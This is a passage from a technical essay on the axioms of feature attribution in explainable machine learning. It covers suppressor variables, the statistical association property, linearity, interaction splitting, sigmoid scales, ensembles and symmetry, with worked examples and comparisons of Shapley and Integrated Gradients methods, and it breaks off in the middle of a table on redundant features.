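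Shuffling errs on the side of keeping features. In the example, a scientist could safely discard $x_2$ because it makes no difference once $x_1$ is known, as long as the inputs look like the data. But its average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled records is 0.5, because the model uses it for combinations of feature values that never occur in the data.

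## If a feature is unrelated to the outcome, must its attribution be zero?

The dummy axiom concerns features that the model ignores. Another proposed axiom concerns features that are unrelated to the target, the outcome $Y$ that the model learns to predict. If feature $i$ is statistically independent of the target, its attribution must be zero:

$$X_i \perp Y \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0.$$

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) adopted this condition as a tentative definition of an important feature, and later papers call it the statistical association property. It is appealing because it matches how people read attributions. A doctor who learns that a diagnosis depended mainly on one patch of a scan will usually assume that the patch has something to do with the disease. But whether a feature is unrelated to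 the outcome depends on the data, not the model, so the axiom can require zero attribution for a feature that the model uses heavily.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose the target $Z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model has to predict it from two features, $x_1 = Z + D$ and $x_2 = D$. The noise $D$ is independent of $Z$ and equals −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. A guess based on $x_2$ alone is right half the time. The best guess from $x_1$ alone is right two-thirds of the time, because $Z$ can be determined with certainty only when $x_1$ is 3 or −3, and both values of $Z$ are equally likely otherwise. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ equals $Z$, so a model that uses both features can always be right.

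Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the target on its own, but it lets a model remove noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. In photographs, lighting and weather can also be suppressors.

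At $Z = 1$ and $D = 2$, the explicand is $(3, 2)$ and the model's output is 1. Because the model is linear, Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both multiply each feature's weight by its value, which gives 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. Marginal Shapley gives the same attributions because both features have mean zero. All three methods therefore violate the statistical association property.

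*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how a nonzero attribution to a feature unrelated to the outcome could mislead. In its example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has already eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrate intake both raise glucose but are independent of each other. A high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast, so the Shapley values for a high carbohydrate intake are negative. Someone could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

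### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, when they treated the weights of linear classifiers as maps of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this can fail. In one example, one measurement channel records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier, $x_1 - x_2$, gives both channels weights of the same size, although only the first contains the signal. In another example, the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it.

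They distinguish a model's weights, which specify how to combine the measurements to extract a signal, from its pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad a_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, f(x))}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

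In the example, the output $Z$ has variance 1, covariance 1 with $x_1 = Z + D$, and covariance 0 with $x_2 = D$, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$, while the weights are $(1, -1)$. If the features were uncorrelated, the formula would multiply each weight by a positive number, so a non-zero weight would always give a non-zero entry in the pattern.

A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because it shows where a brain function is located. An engineer building a device to read a paralysed patient's intentions needs the weights, including the one on the heartbeat channel, to extract the signal accurately.

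### Which methods give credit to suppressors

Wilming and colleagues checked whether newer explanation methods have the same problem. They considered two equally common classes, $Y = 1$ and $Y = -1$. The average of $x_1$ is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and the average of $x_2$ is 0 in both. The features have Gaussian noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights satisfy $w_2 = -w_1\, c\, s_1/s_2$, so it uses $x_2$ whenever the noise is correlated. Because they knew this classifier exactly, they could derive a formula for each method's result without training a model. The table gives the results for the suppressor, $x_2$.

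| Method | Result for $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $w_2$ |
| LIME, which fits a simple model near the explicand | proportional to $w_2$ |
| Marginal Shapley | $w_2 x_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$ |
| Permutation importance, the increase in error when a feature is shuffled | $2 w_2^2 s_2^2$ |
| Conditional Shapley | usually non-zero, and dependent on both features |
| Pattern | 0 |
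| Expected output given the value of $x_2$ | 0 for every value |

The Integrated Gradients formula in Wilming and colleagues' paper mistakenly includes the squares of the features, since the gradient of a linear model is constant. The table gives the corrected formula, under which $x_2$ still has a nonzero attribution unless it equals its baseline value. Ranking the features and trusting only the top ones wouldn't solve the problem either, because with a correlation of −0.8 and little noise in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative feature's.

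Conditional Shapley fails even though it takes the distribution of the data into account. In the example with $Z$ and $D$, the conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z \mid x_1]\bigr).$$

At $(3, 2)$ this is zero, because $x_1 = 3$ already implies that $Z = 1$. At $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ alone does not determine $Z$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ together do, so each feature gets $1/2$.

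The last two methods in the table compare the model's output with one feature at a time. They give the suppressor zero attribution because the best classifier's output is unrelated to $x_2$. They would give it a nonzero attribution for a worse classifier whose output is related to $x_2$.

A method that uses only the model's function and the explicand cannot determine whether a feature is a suppressor. Suppose that $x_1$ is a person's income, $x_2$ is their spending, the two are independent, and the target is their savings. The model $x_1 - x_2$ is again exact, but now $x_2$ is related to the target. The function is unchanged, so such a method must give $x_2$ the same attribution in both cases. If it gives zero to the noise, it must also give zero to spending. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple linear model without knowing how its training data arose.

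*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported that LIME, SHAP and several other methods gave credit to suppressors in simulations. It also noted that the problem's size in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications. The formulas prove that the problem can occur, but they don't show how often suppressors mislead people who work with real data.

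### The model does use the feature

The main objection to the statistical association property is that an attribution of zero would misdescribe the model. The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$ both occur in the data, and the correct prediction is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. They differ only in $x_2$, so the model must use $x_2$ to distinguish them. If one is the explicand and the other is the baseline, $x_2$ must have a non-zero attribution under Sundararajan and colleagues' first requirement, but the statistical association property requires its attribution to be zero.

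The property also conflicts with the combination of linearity, the dummy axiom and completeness. Linearity lets us treat $x_1$ and $-x_2$ as separate models, as we did with the terms of $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ earlier. With a baseline of zero, the dummy axiom and completeness then require attributions of $(3, -2)$ at $(3, 2)$, so anyone who wants $x_2$ to get zero has to give up one of the three axioms.

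Completeness alone can contradict this property. In a variant of an example by Martin and Haufe, two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature alone helps to predict the target, so the property requires both attributions to be zero. But the model $x_1x_2$ predicts the target perfectly. Its output is 1 at $(1, 1)$ and 0 on average, so complete attributions at that point must sum to 1. The property could also require attribution methods to miss genes that cause a disease only in combination, which some hope these methods will identify.

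The property can also make a faulty model harder to debug. Suppose a developer accidentally trains the model $f = x_2$, whose predictions are no better than chance. To find the fault, the developer needs to know that the output depends on $x_2$, but the property requires $x_2$ to have zero attribution. If the training labels were random, the property would require zero attribution for every feature, regardless of what the model had learned.

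This counts against Haufe and colleagues' claim that explanations must have the property if people are to diagnose models with them. They accept that a developer may want to find all the features a model uses, for instance to remove the rest, and that no single explanation can meet every need. They argue more broadly that researchers should first define the question an explanation has to answer, then prove and test that a method answers it. They regard axioms such as dummy as useful sanity checks that don't define a correct explanation.

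They also argue that measuring how much performance drops when a feature is removed cannot replace such a definition. In the example, removing $x_2$ reduces the best possible accuracy from 100% to two-thirds, so this test would count a large attribution to $x_2$ as correct. That is the right result if the question is whether the model needs $x_2$, but it does not show that $x_2$ is related to the target.

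The property also applies only when a feature is exactly independent of the target, and Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with it. If $x_2$ were $D + 0.01Z$, it would no longer be independent of $Z$, and the property would allow it any attribution. They acknowledge that they don't know what non-zero value would be correct.

### Changing the input and changing the world

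Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a feature. As Janzing and colleagues pointed out, changing a number entered into a program is different from changing the thing that number measures. If we enter $x_2 = 0$ instead of 2, the input changes from $(3, 2)$ to $(3, 0)$ and the output rises from 1 to 3. If the noise itself changes from 2 to 0, both features fall by 2, so the input becomes $(1, 0)$ and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues use a nearly identical example to question whether such a model bases its decisions on $x_2$.

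The attribution of −2 describes how the function responds to its second input, whereas an attribution of zero would describe how the second feature is related to the outcome. These descriptions can also differ in the opposite direction. If we add a feature $x_3 = Z + E$, where $E$ is further independent noise, the model $x_1 - x_2$, which is already exact, ignores it.

| Feature | Used by the model | Related to the target | Must be zero under |
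|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = Z + D$ | Yes | Yes | Neither axiom |
| $x_2 = D$ | Yes | No | Statistical association property |
| $x_3 = Z + E$ | No | Yes | Dummy axiom |

The pattern for this model is $(1, 0, 1)$, which violates the dummy axiom by giving the unused $x_3$ as much credit as $x_1$. When $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, Integrated Gradients gives $(3, -2, 0)$, which satisfies the dummy axiom but violates the statistical association property.

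Neither kind of attribution is enough to answer some practical questions. Suppose an employer's test favours some groups of applicants, so that a score $x_1$ is the applicant's ability $Z$ plus an advantage $D$ that depends only on their group. A model that also takes $x_2 = D$ as an input can recover the applicant's ability by computing $x_1 - x_2$. An auditor who saw the attribution of −2 to $x_2$ might suspect discrimination and forbid its use, but the predictions would then depend on the biased score.

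Now suppose the test is fair, so that $x_1 = Z$, but the model still computes $x_1 - x_2$. It then penalises some groups for no reason. The attribution to $x_2$ is again −2 whenever $x_2 = 2$, and the statistical association property again requires zero. The auditor can distinguish the two cases by checking the average prediction for each group, which is constant across groups in the first case and equals $-x_2$ in the second.

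*Feature salience* (2026) describes a similar problem with watermarks in images. If a watermark appears more often in one class, a network may use it as a shortcut. A network may also detect a watermark only to cancel its effect on other pixels, in which case the network doesn't necessarily perform worse on images without watermarks. The watermark can get a large attribution in both cases, so the attributions alone don't show whether the network has learned a shortcut.

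### Methods designed to exclude suppressors

Recent methods extend patterns beyond linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal. This method first approximates the model near the explicand with a linear one, for example with LIME, and then converts the linear model's weights into a pattern. On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images, PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods and gave less credit to irrelevant features.

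Some XAI-TRIS tasks require a network to tell a T-shape from an L-shape against a noisy background. *EXACT* (2024) explains that smoothing the noise makes background pixels suppressors by correlating them with pixels in the shape. The benchmark treats the pixels related to the class as the correct explanation, so a method that accurately reported a network's use of the background would score worse.

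Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that uses causal knowledge. Instead of observing the other features in a set $S$, it imagines setting them by intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(S)$. The contribution of feature $j$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

Suppose that in the original example $x_2$ is the noise itself and is a cause of $x_1$. If we set $x_1$ by hand, it no longer depends on $Z$ or $x_2$, so learning $x_2$ doesn't help to predict $Z$. Therefore $x_2$, the suppressor, gets zero in every ordering. If we set $x_2$ by hand, $x_1$ still depends on $Z$, and knowing the noise makes $x_1$ more informative, but this benefit counts towards the attribution of $x_1$. At $(1, 0)$ the attributions are $(1/2, 0)$, which sum to less than the output of 1, so the method doesn't satisfy completeness.

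The causal version also handles the product of two signs better than the statistical association property does. At $(1, 1)$ it gives each feature $1/2$, although each is independent of the target on its own. This technically violates the property. Martin and Haufe's proof that their method satisfies the property assumes that the causal graph accounts for every independence in the data, but here the independence arises only because each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative.

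The method requires knowing or estimating which features cause which, and fitting two predictors for each feature and each set of other features. Its formula uses the target $Y$ where most attribution methods use the model's output, so it cannot show that a particular model has learned to use the wrong feature.

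## If the model is a sum, must the attributions add up in the same way?

Linearity says that they must. If a model equals $af + bg$ for two models $f$ and $g$ and two numbers $a$ and $b$, then for every feature and every explicand

$$\phi_i(af + bg) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g).$$

Sundararajan and Najmi justify this by describing an attribution as a kind of forced linearization. It turns any function into a sum with one number per feature, so it should keep any linear structure the function already has. Sundararajan and colleagues give the same reason for deep networks.

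Sarpong and Commey state the axiom as game theory does, in terms of value functions. It carries over to models only if the value function of $af + bg$ is the same weighted sum of the value functions of $f$ and $g$. The baseline, marginal and conditional value functions meet this condition because substituting values and taking averages both preserve sums. Huang and Marques-Silva base their value function on which features guarantee the prediction. It does not meet the condition, because its attributions stay the same when the model's output doubles.

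### Models without interactions

An additive model has the form $f(x) = c + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, with a separate function for each feature. Three of the axioms completely determine its attributions.

1. The function $f_j$ depends only on $x_j$, so the dummy axiom gives every other feature zero.
2. Completeness then gives $x_j$ the whole change, $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$.
3. Linearity adds up the results for the separate functions. The constant $c$ contributes nothing.

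Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove the result of the first two steps as a proposition. They also bound how far a method satisfying such axioms can be from gradient times input. For the model $3x_1 + x_2^2$ at $(2, 4)$ with baseline zero, the attributions must be 6 and 16. Gradient times input gives 6 and 32, which is possible because the method isn't complete.

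Most of the main methods agree on these models. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that the two methods coincide whenever the functions $f_j$ are differentiable. Marginal Shapley differs only in its reference point, giving $x_j$ the value $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the data. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) finds this pattern in the weighted naive Bayes classifier, which adds up one contribution per feature on the log-odds scale. The Shapley values differ from those contributions by a shift that is the same for every person, so both give the same distance between two people's explanations.

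Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) checked the agreement in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* by fitting an additive model to US census data and computing its attributions with KernelSHAP, which does not use the model's structure. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the curve that the model had learned.

Linearity alone would not produce this agreement. Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard completeness and the dummy axiom as too restrictive and keep only linearity. They assign attributions to simple functions, each equal to 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, and build other models as sums of these. In one version with two features between 0 and 1, the attribution of $x_1$ is the model's average output over all values of $x_2$. For the model $f = x_2$, this gives $x_1$ an attribution of $1/2$ even though the model doesn't use it.

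Conditional Shapley also departs from the common answer when features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg take the model $x_1 + x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Learning $x_1$ changes the expected value of $x_2$ to $\rho x_1$, and the result is

$$\phi_1 = \left(1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,x_2.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the attributions at $(2, 0)$ are 2.5 and −0.5, where marginal Shapley gives 2 and 0.

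An attribution is easy to misinterpret even when the methods agree on it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with a single feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x = 1$ has an output of 2 and the average output is 0, so the attribution is 2. The score is already at its maximum, but the person might conclude from the attribution that a higher $x$ would raise it further. The attribution compares the explicand with a reference point and does not describe the slope at the explicand. An impossibility theorem generalizes this limitation to complete and linear methods.

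### Dividing an interaction

Attribution methods can disagree when a single term contains two features, as Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients did for $x_1^2x_2$ in an earlier example. Swapping the exponents gives $x_1x_2^2$, which shows the source of the difference at $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero.

In Baseline Shapley, the feature added first contributes nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second contributes 1, so each feature gets $1/2$ on average over the two orders. For Integrated Gradients, the gradients along the path are $\alpha^2$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha^2$ for $x_2$, which integrate to $1/3$ and $2/3$. With baseline zero, Integrated Gradients divides a term $x_1^a x_2^b$ in the ratio $a : b$, while Baseline Shapley splits it equally regardless of the exponents.

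Linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom allow both answers, and many others. One method that satisfies all three axioms adds the features in a fixed order and assigns each its marginal contribution. It gives $(0, 1)$ if $x_1$ comes first and $(1, 0)$ if $x_2$ does. We can get any division in between by mixing the two orders in different proportions.

How much the choice matters depends on the distance from the baseline. Feng and colleagues derive formulas for $x_1x_2^2$ with any baseline, and subtracting one from the other shows that the two methods' attributions for $x_1$ differ by

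$$\tfrac{1}{6}(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 - x'_2)^2.$$

Feng and colleagues also trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated records from models with several kinds of interaction. The differences between the methods were not very large, and the simulations were limited. They recommend Baseline Shapley mainly for convenience, because it also works for tree-based models, which have no useful gradient.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on two further functions at $(5, 1)$, again with baseline zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, which equals 216, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the feature values, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which equals 1, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_2$, because it is the smaller feature all along the path. Their paper gives the Baseline Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5, but the correct values are $1/2$ each,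 because raising either feature alone leaves the minimum at zero. The methods still disagree after this correction, since Integrated Gradients credits only the feature that limits the output, even though the output needs both.

### Decomposing the function

These disagreements are easier to see after splitting the model into a constant, a function of each feature alone, and interaction terms for pairs and larger groups:

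$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S).$$

Bordt and von Luxburg call this a generalized additive model with interactions. Any function has many such decompositions, because part of an interaction can always move into the terms for single features. They prove that a value function selects one of them, provided that $v(N) = f(x)$ and $v(S)$ depends only on the values of the features in $S$. Its terms are

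$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |L|}\, v(L).$$

The converse also holds, so choosing a value function and choosing a decomposition are the same decision. The Shapley value then divides each term equally among the features in it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

The model $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ illustrates this. With baseline $(0, 0)$, its decomposition is the formula as written. With baseline $(1, 2)$, the same function decomposes into $5 + 5(x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 2) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 2)$. The table gives the value of each term at $(2, 4)$.

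| Baseline | Constant | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Interaction | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | $(10, 4)$ |
| $(1, 2)$ | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | $(6, 3)$ |

The size of the interaction therefore depends on the reference point, which the user has to choose. The user also has to choose a rule for dividing the interaction among the features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) also separates these choices, classifying explanation methods by which of three decompositions they use and by how they treat higher-order interactions. Functional ANOVA makes the decomposition unique by requiring each interaction to be uncorrelated with the terms for smaller groups of the same features. This decomposition is usually hard to compute, but *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition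 for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) obtains it for models with categorical features and calculates Shapley values from its terms.

Dividing the interactions among the features loses information. With baseline zero, the additive model $5x_1 + x_2$ has attributions $(10, 4)$ at $(2, 4)$, the same as $3x_1 + x_1x_2$. If $x_2$ fell to 0, the first model's output would drop to 10 and the second's to 6, which no one could predict from the attributions.

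Bordt and von Luxburg address this by reporting interactions separately. Their $n$-Shapley values assign a number to every group of up to $n$ features, and if the chosen decomposition has no interactions among more than $n$ features, these numbers are exactly its terms. The resulting explanation is much longer and harder to estimate. With too few samples, they found interactions that disappeared when they used more. They could estimate an interaction among three features precisely, but one among seven would have needed an impractical number of samples.

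They also measured how much some standard classifiers rely on interactions between features. On four datasets with relatively few features, additive models were often about as accurate as more complex ones, though on the harder datasets some model with interactions usually did slightly better. A nearest-neighbour classifier relied heavily on interactions and tended to be less accurate than the additive model. So for tabular data, a developer can sometimes choose an additive model and avoid having to divide interactions among features.

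### Does conditional Shapley violate linearity?

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that conditional Shapley violates linearity as well as the dummy axiom. They return to the data in which $x = 5$ and $y = 5$ occur only together, in one rare record, and add the model $x$ to the model $y^2$. The table gives the attributions at $(5, 5)$ as the probability of that record approaches zero.

| Model | Features included | Attribution to $x$ | Attribution to $y$ |
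|---|---|---|---|
| $y^2$ | $y$ | | 22.5 |
| $x$ | $x$ | 4 | |
| $y^2$ | $x$ and $y$ | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| $x$ | $x$ and $y$ | 2 | 2 |
| $y^2 + x$ | $x$ and $y$ | 13.25 | 13.25 |

Sundararajan and Najmi treat $y^2$ as a function of $y$ alone and $x$ as a function of $x$ alone. Feature $y$ then gets 22.5 from the first model and 0 from the second, but 13.25 from their sum. The totals differ because each separate model has one feature, while the sum has two. If we keep both features in all three models, $y$ gets $11.25 + 2 = 13.25$, as linearity requires.

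Conditional attributions add up in general, since the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values are additive whenever the value function is, and *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) proves that conditional explanations are linear in the model. In their example against the dummy axiom, Sundararajan and Najmi treated $y^2$ as a function of both features. With both features included, linearity holds and the dummy axiom fails. Dropping the unused feature removes the dummy violation, but then the attributions no longer add up. The supposed failures of linearity and the dummy axiom are therefore the same failure.

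The example shows that conditional attributions depend on which features the explanation includes, even when the model ignores some of them. Kumar and colleagues describe a related case in which a third feature, $C$, is an exact copy of $B$. Without $C$, feature $A$ comes before $B$ in half of all orderings. With $C$, $A$ comes before both $B$ and $C$ in a third of them. If $A$ contributes a different amount when $B$ is known, its attribution changes, even though $C$ adds no information.

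This matters for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity on the diabetes data with only two trees of depth two. Each tree can use at most three features, so the two may well use different ones. The trees' conditional attributions average to the forest's only if the analyst includes all the forest's features when explaining each tree.

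### What does it mean to add two models?

Kumar and colleagues object to additivity, the unweighted form of linearity. They cite a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and dummy. Adding two games can make sense when they represent costs on a single bill, but the sum of two arbitrary games may not correspond to anything.

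The objection has some force for models, because linearity covers every way of writing a function as a sum, including those that nobody has a use for. The product $x_1x_2$ equals $\tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1 - x_2)^2$, so its attributions must equal those of the first term minus those of the second, even if no one built the model that way. The argument from preserving linear structure is most convincing for sums that are visible in the model.

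Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of dropping the axiom. They describe an alternative method that satisfies completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom by giving zero to dummy features and dividing the total equally among the rest. For the model $100x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero, this method gives each feature 50.5, while linearity leads to 100 and 1. They conclude that additivity seems necessary for a method of this kind to give meaningful numbers for an additive model.

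They then argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for other models. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each have mean zero, every feature gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. At $(10, 0.1)$ the product is 1 and both features get $1/2$, yet raising $x_2$ by 1 would add 10 to the output and raising $x_1$ by 1 would add only 0.1. The equal split is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which change would affect the output most. The expected output is zero until all the features are known, so they play equal roles in the value function. Symmetry and completeness then force the equal split, so linearity is not the cause.

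*Feature Importance* (2023) similarly argues that nobody should expect importance to be additive when features interact. Despite the wording, this is an objection to completeness, which concerns the sum of different features' attributions, and not to linearity, which concerns the sum of the same feature's attributions across different models.

### When a sigmoid follows the sum

Many classifiers compute a sum and then pass it through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The sum is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the class is present to the probability that it is absent. A model can be additive in log-odds and still have interactions in its probabilities, because one feature's effect on the probability depends on how close to 0 or 1 the probability already is given the other features.

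*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a medical triage note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper therefore applies KernelSHAP to the log-odds. The probability scale shrinks the effect most for methods that remove one feature at a time. If removing the second sign as well lowered the log-odds by another 1.7, the probability would fall to 0.750, and Baseline Shapley would average the small drop and the large one, giving each sign about 0.12 on the probability scale.

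*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that the scale can change more than the size of the attributions. It derives Shapley values for models with two independent, normally distributed features and compares three outputs: the sum before the link function, the probability, and the final yes-or-no decision. Its formulas cover the probit model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the sum is $1 + x_1 + x_2$, and the features have mean 0 and standard deviations 2 and 1. At $(0, 0)$, both attributions are zero for the sum, but they are 0.135 and 0.048 for the probability.

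The difference arises because learning a feature's value also removes uncertainty. When a feature is unknown, the model's probability is averaged over a wide range of possible sums, which pulls the average towards $1/2$. Learning that the feature equals its mean leaves the expected sum unchanged but raises the expected probability. If $x_2$ rises slightly above its mean, it becomes the only feature with credit for the sum, but $x_1$ still has more credit for the probability.

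With a single baseline, Baseline Shapley gives a feature of an additive model the same sign on both scales, because the feature moves the sum and the probability in the same direction in every ordering.

None of this violates linearity. The sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the sigmoids, so the axiom does not require attributions for the probability to match those for the log-odds. An analyst still has to decide which output to explain. Log-odds keep an additive model additive, but Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) note in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that probabilities are often easier for non-technical colleagues to understand. A bank that uses a model to estimate its expected losses also needs the probability.

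### Ensembles

The best practical argument for linearity comes from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) both justify the axiom this way. If a bank's score is 70% of one model's output plus 30% of another's, income's attribution should be 70% of its attribution in the first model plus 30% of its attribution in the second. The sum has an obvious meaning here because the bank computes it. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that linearity makes attributions for ensembles of networks easy to compute, and extends the axiom to scores for pairs of interacting features.

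Linearity also rules out some common ways of simplifying explanations, such as taking the absolute values of attributions before averaging them. Suppose one model contains the term $3x_1$, the other contains $-3x_1$, and the ensemble weights them equally. The ensemble doesn't depend on $x_1$, and averaging the signed attributions correctly gives zero. Averaging their absolute values would give $x_1$ a nonzero attribution even though its effects cancel. The zero does hide the disagreement between the two models, so a developer who wants to find it has to look at each model's attributions separately.

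The attributions add up only on the scale where the ensemble combines its members. If a random forest averages its trees' probabilities, its attributions are the averages of the trees' attributions on the probability scale. Boosted trees for classification usually add their outputs as log-odds, so their attributions add up on that scale and not after the sigmoid. In stacked models, a second model takes the first models' predictions as inputs, and if it is non-linear, the linearity axiom gives no rule for combining the explanations. Chen, Lundberg and Lee's method divides the final output among the first models' predictions, then divides each prediction's share among the original features in proportion to their attributions in the model that made the prediction.

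## If features play equal roles, or the output rises with a feature, must the attributions show it?

Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom do not determine how to divide an interaction between features. They even allow one feature to get all the credit for $x_1x_2$. Symmetry rules this out by requiring equal attributions for features with equal roles. Monotonicity axioms require a feature's attribution to grow, or at least not shrink, when its effect on the output grows.

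### Equal roles

Sundararajan and Najmi state symmetry with conditions on both the function and the inputs. The function must be symmetric in features $i$ and $j$, which means that exchanging their values never changes the output. The two features must also have the same value in the explicand and the same value in the baseline:

$$f \text{ symmetric in } i \text{ and } j,\quad x_i = x_j,\quad x'_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = \phi_j.$$

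The conditions on the inputs are necessary. The model $x_1 + x_2$ is symmetric, but its features contribute 5 and 1 at $(5, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, and also at $(5, 5)$ with baseline $(0, 4)$.

Few people object to the axiom in this form. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue in *High Dimensional Model Explanations* that an explanation fails a basic test of validity if it depends on the order in which a dataset lists its features.

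The axiom is also weak because it applies only when two features have exactly equal values, which they rarely do. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* reports Lerma and Lucas's criticism that a method can follow the straight path of Integrated Gradients when the values are equal and a different path when they are not. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline zero, such a method could give attributions of $(2, 2)$ at the input $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 4.002)$ at the input $(2, 2.001)$ without violating symmetry.

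Symmetry covers more cases if the attributions must also stay the same when the units of measurement change. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 4)$, we can measure $x_1$ in units of 2 and $x_2$ in units of 4. The product then becomes $8z_1z_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where symmetry and completeness give each feature 4.

Game theory's version of the axiom refers only to the value function. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every set $S$ that contains neither feature, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$. Every Shapley value satisfies this version. A symmetric function with equal inputs produces a symmetric baseline value function, so Baseline Shapley also satisfies the version about models.

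With the other value functions, features that play equal roles can get different attributions, and features that play different roles can get equal ones. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is $x_1 + x_2$ and the features are independent. Feature $x_1$ equals 2 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, and $x_2$ equals 2 with probability $q$ and 1 otherwise. At $(2, 2)$, marginal and conditional Shapley both give $1 - p$ to $x_1$ and $1 - q$ to $x_2$. This failure is mild because the features' averages serve as the baseline here, and they differ when $p \neq q$.

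The opposite case is more serious. When two features are always equal, the conditional value function is symmetric in them even if the model uses only one. This is why conditional Shapley gave each feature $1/4$ for the model $f = x_1$.

### Redundant copies

If a dataset contains the same measurement in two columns and the model uses both, symmetry splits the attribution between the columns, so one important measurement can look like two less important ones. The split can also change the attributions of other features.

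Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be binary features and let $x_3$ always equal $x_2$. The four models below make the same predictions on all possible data. The table gives their Baseline Shapley values when every feature is 1 and the baseline is zero.

| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Copy $x_3$ | $x_2$ and $x_3$ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| $x_1(x_2 + x_3)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
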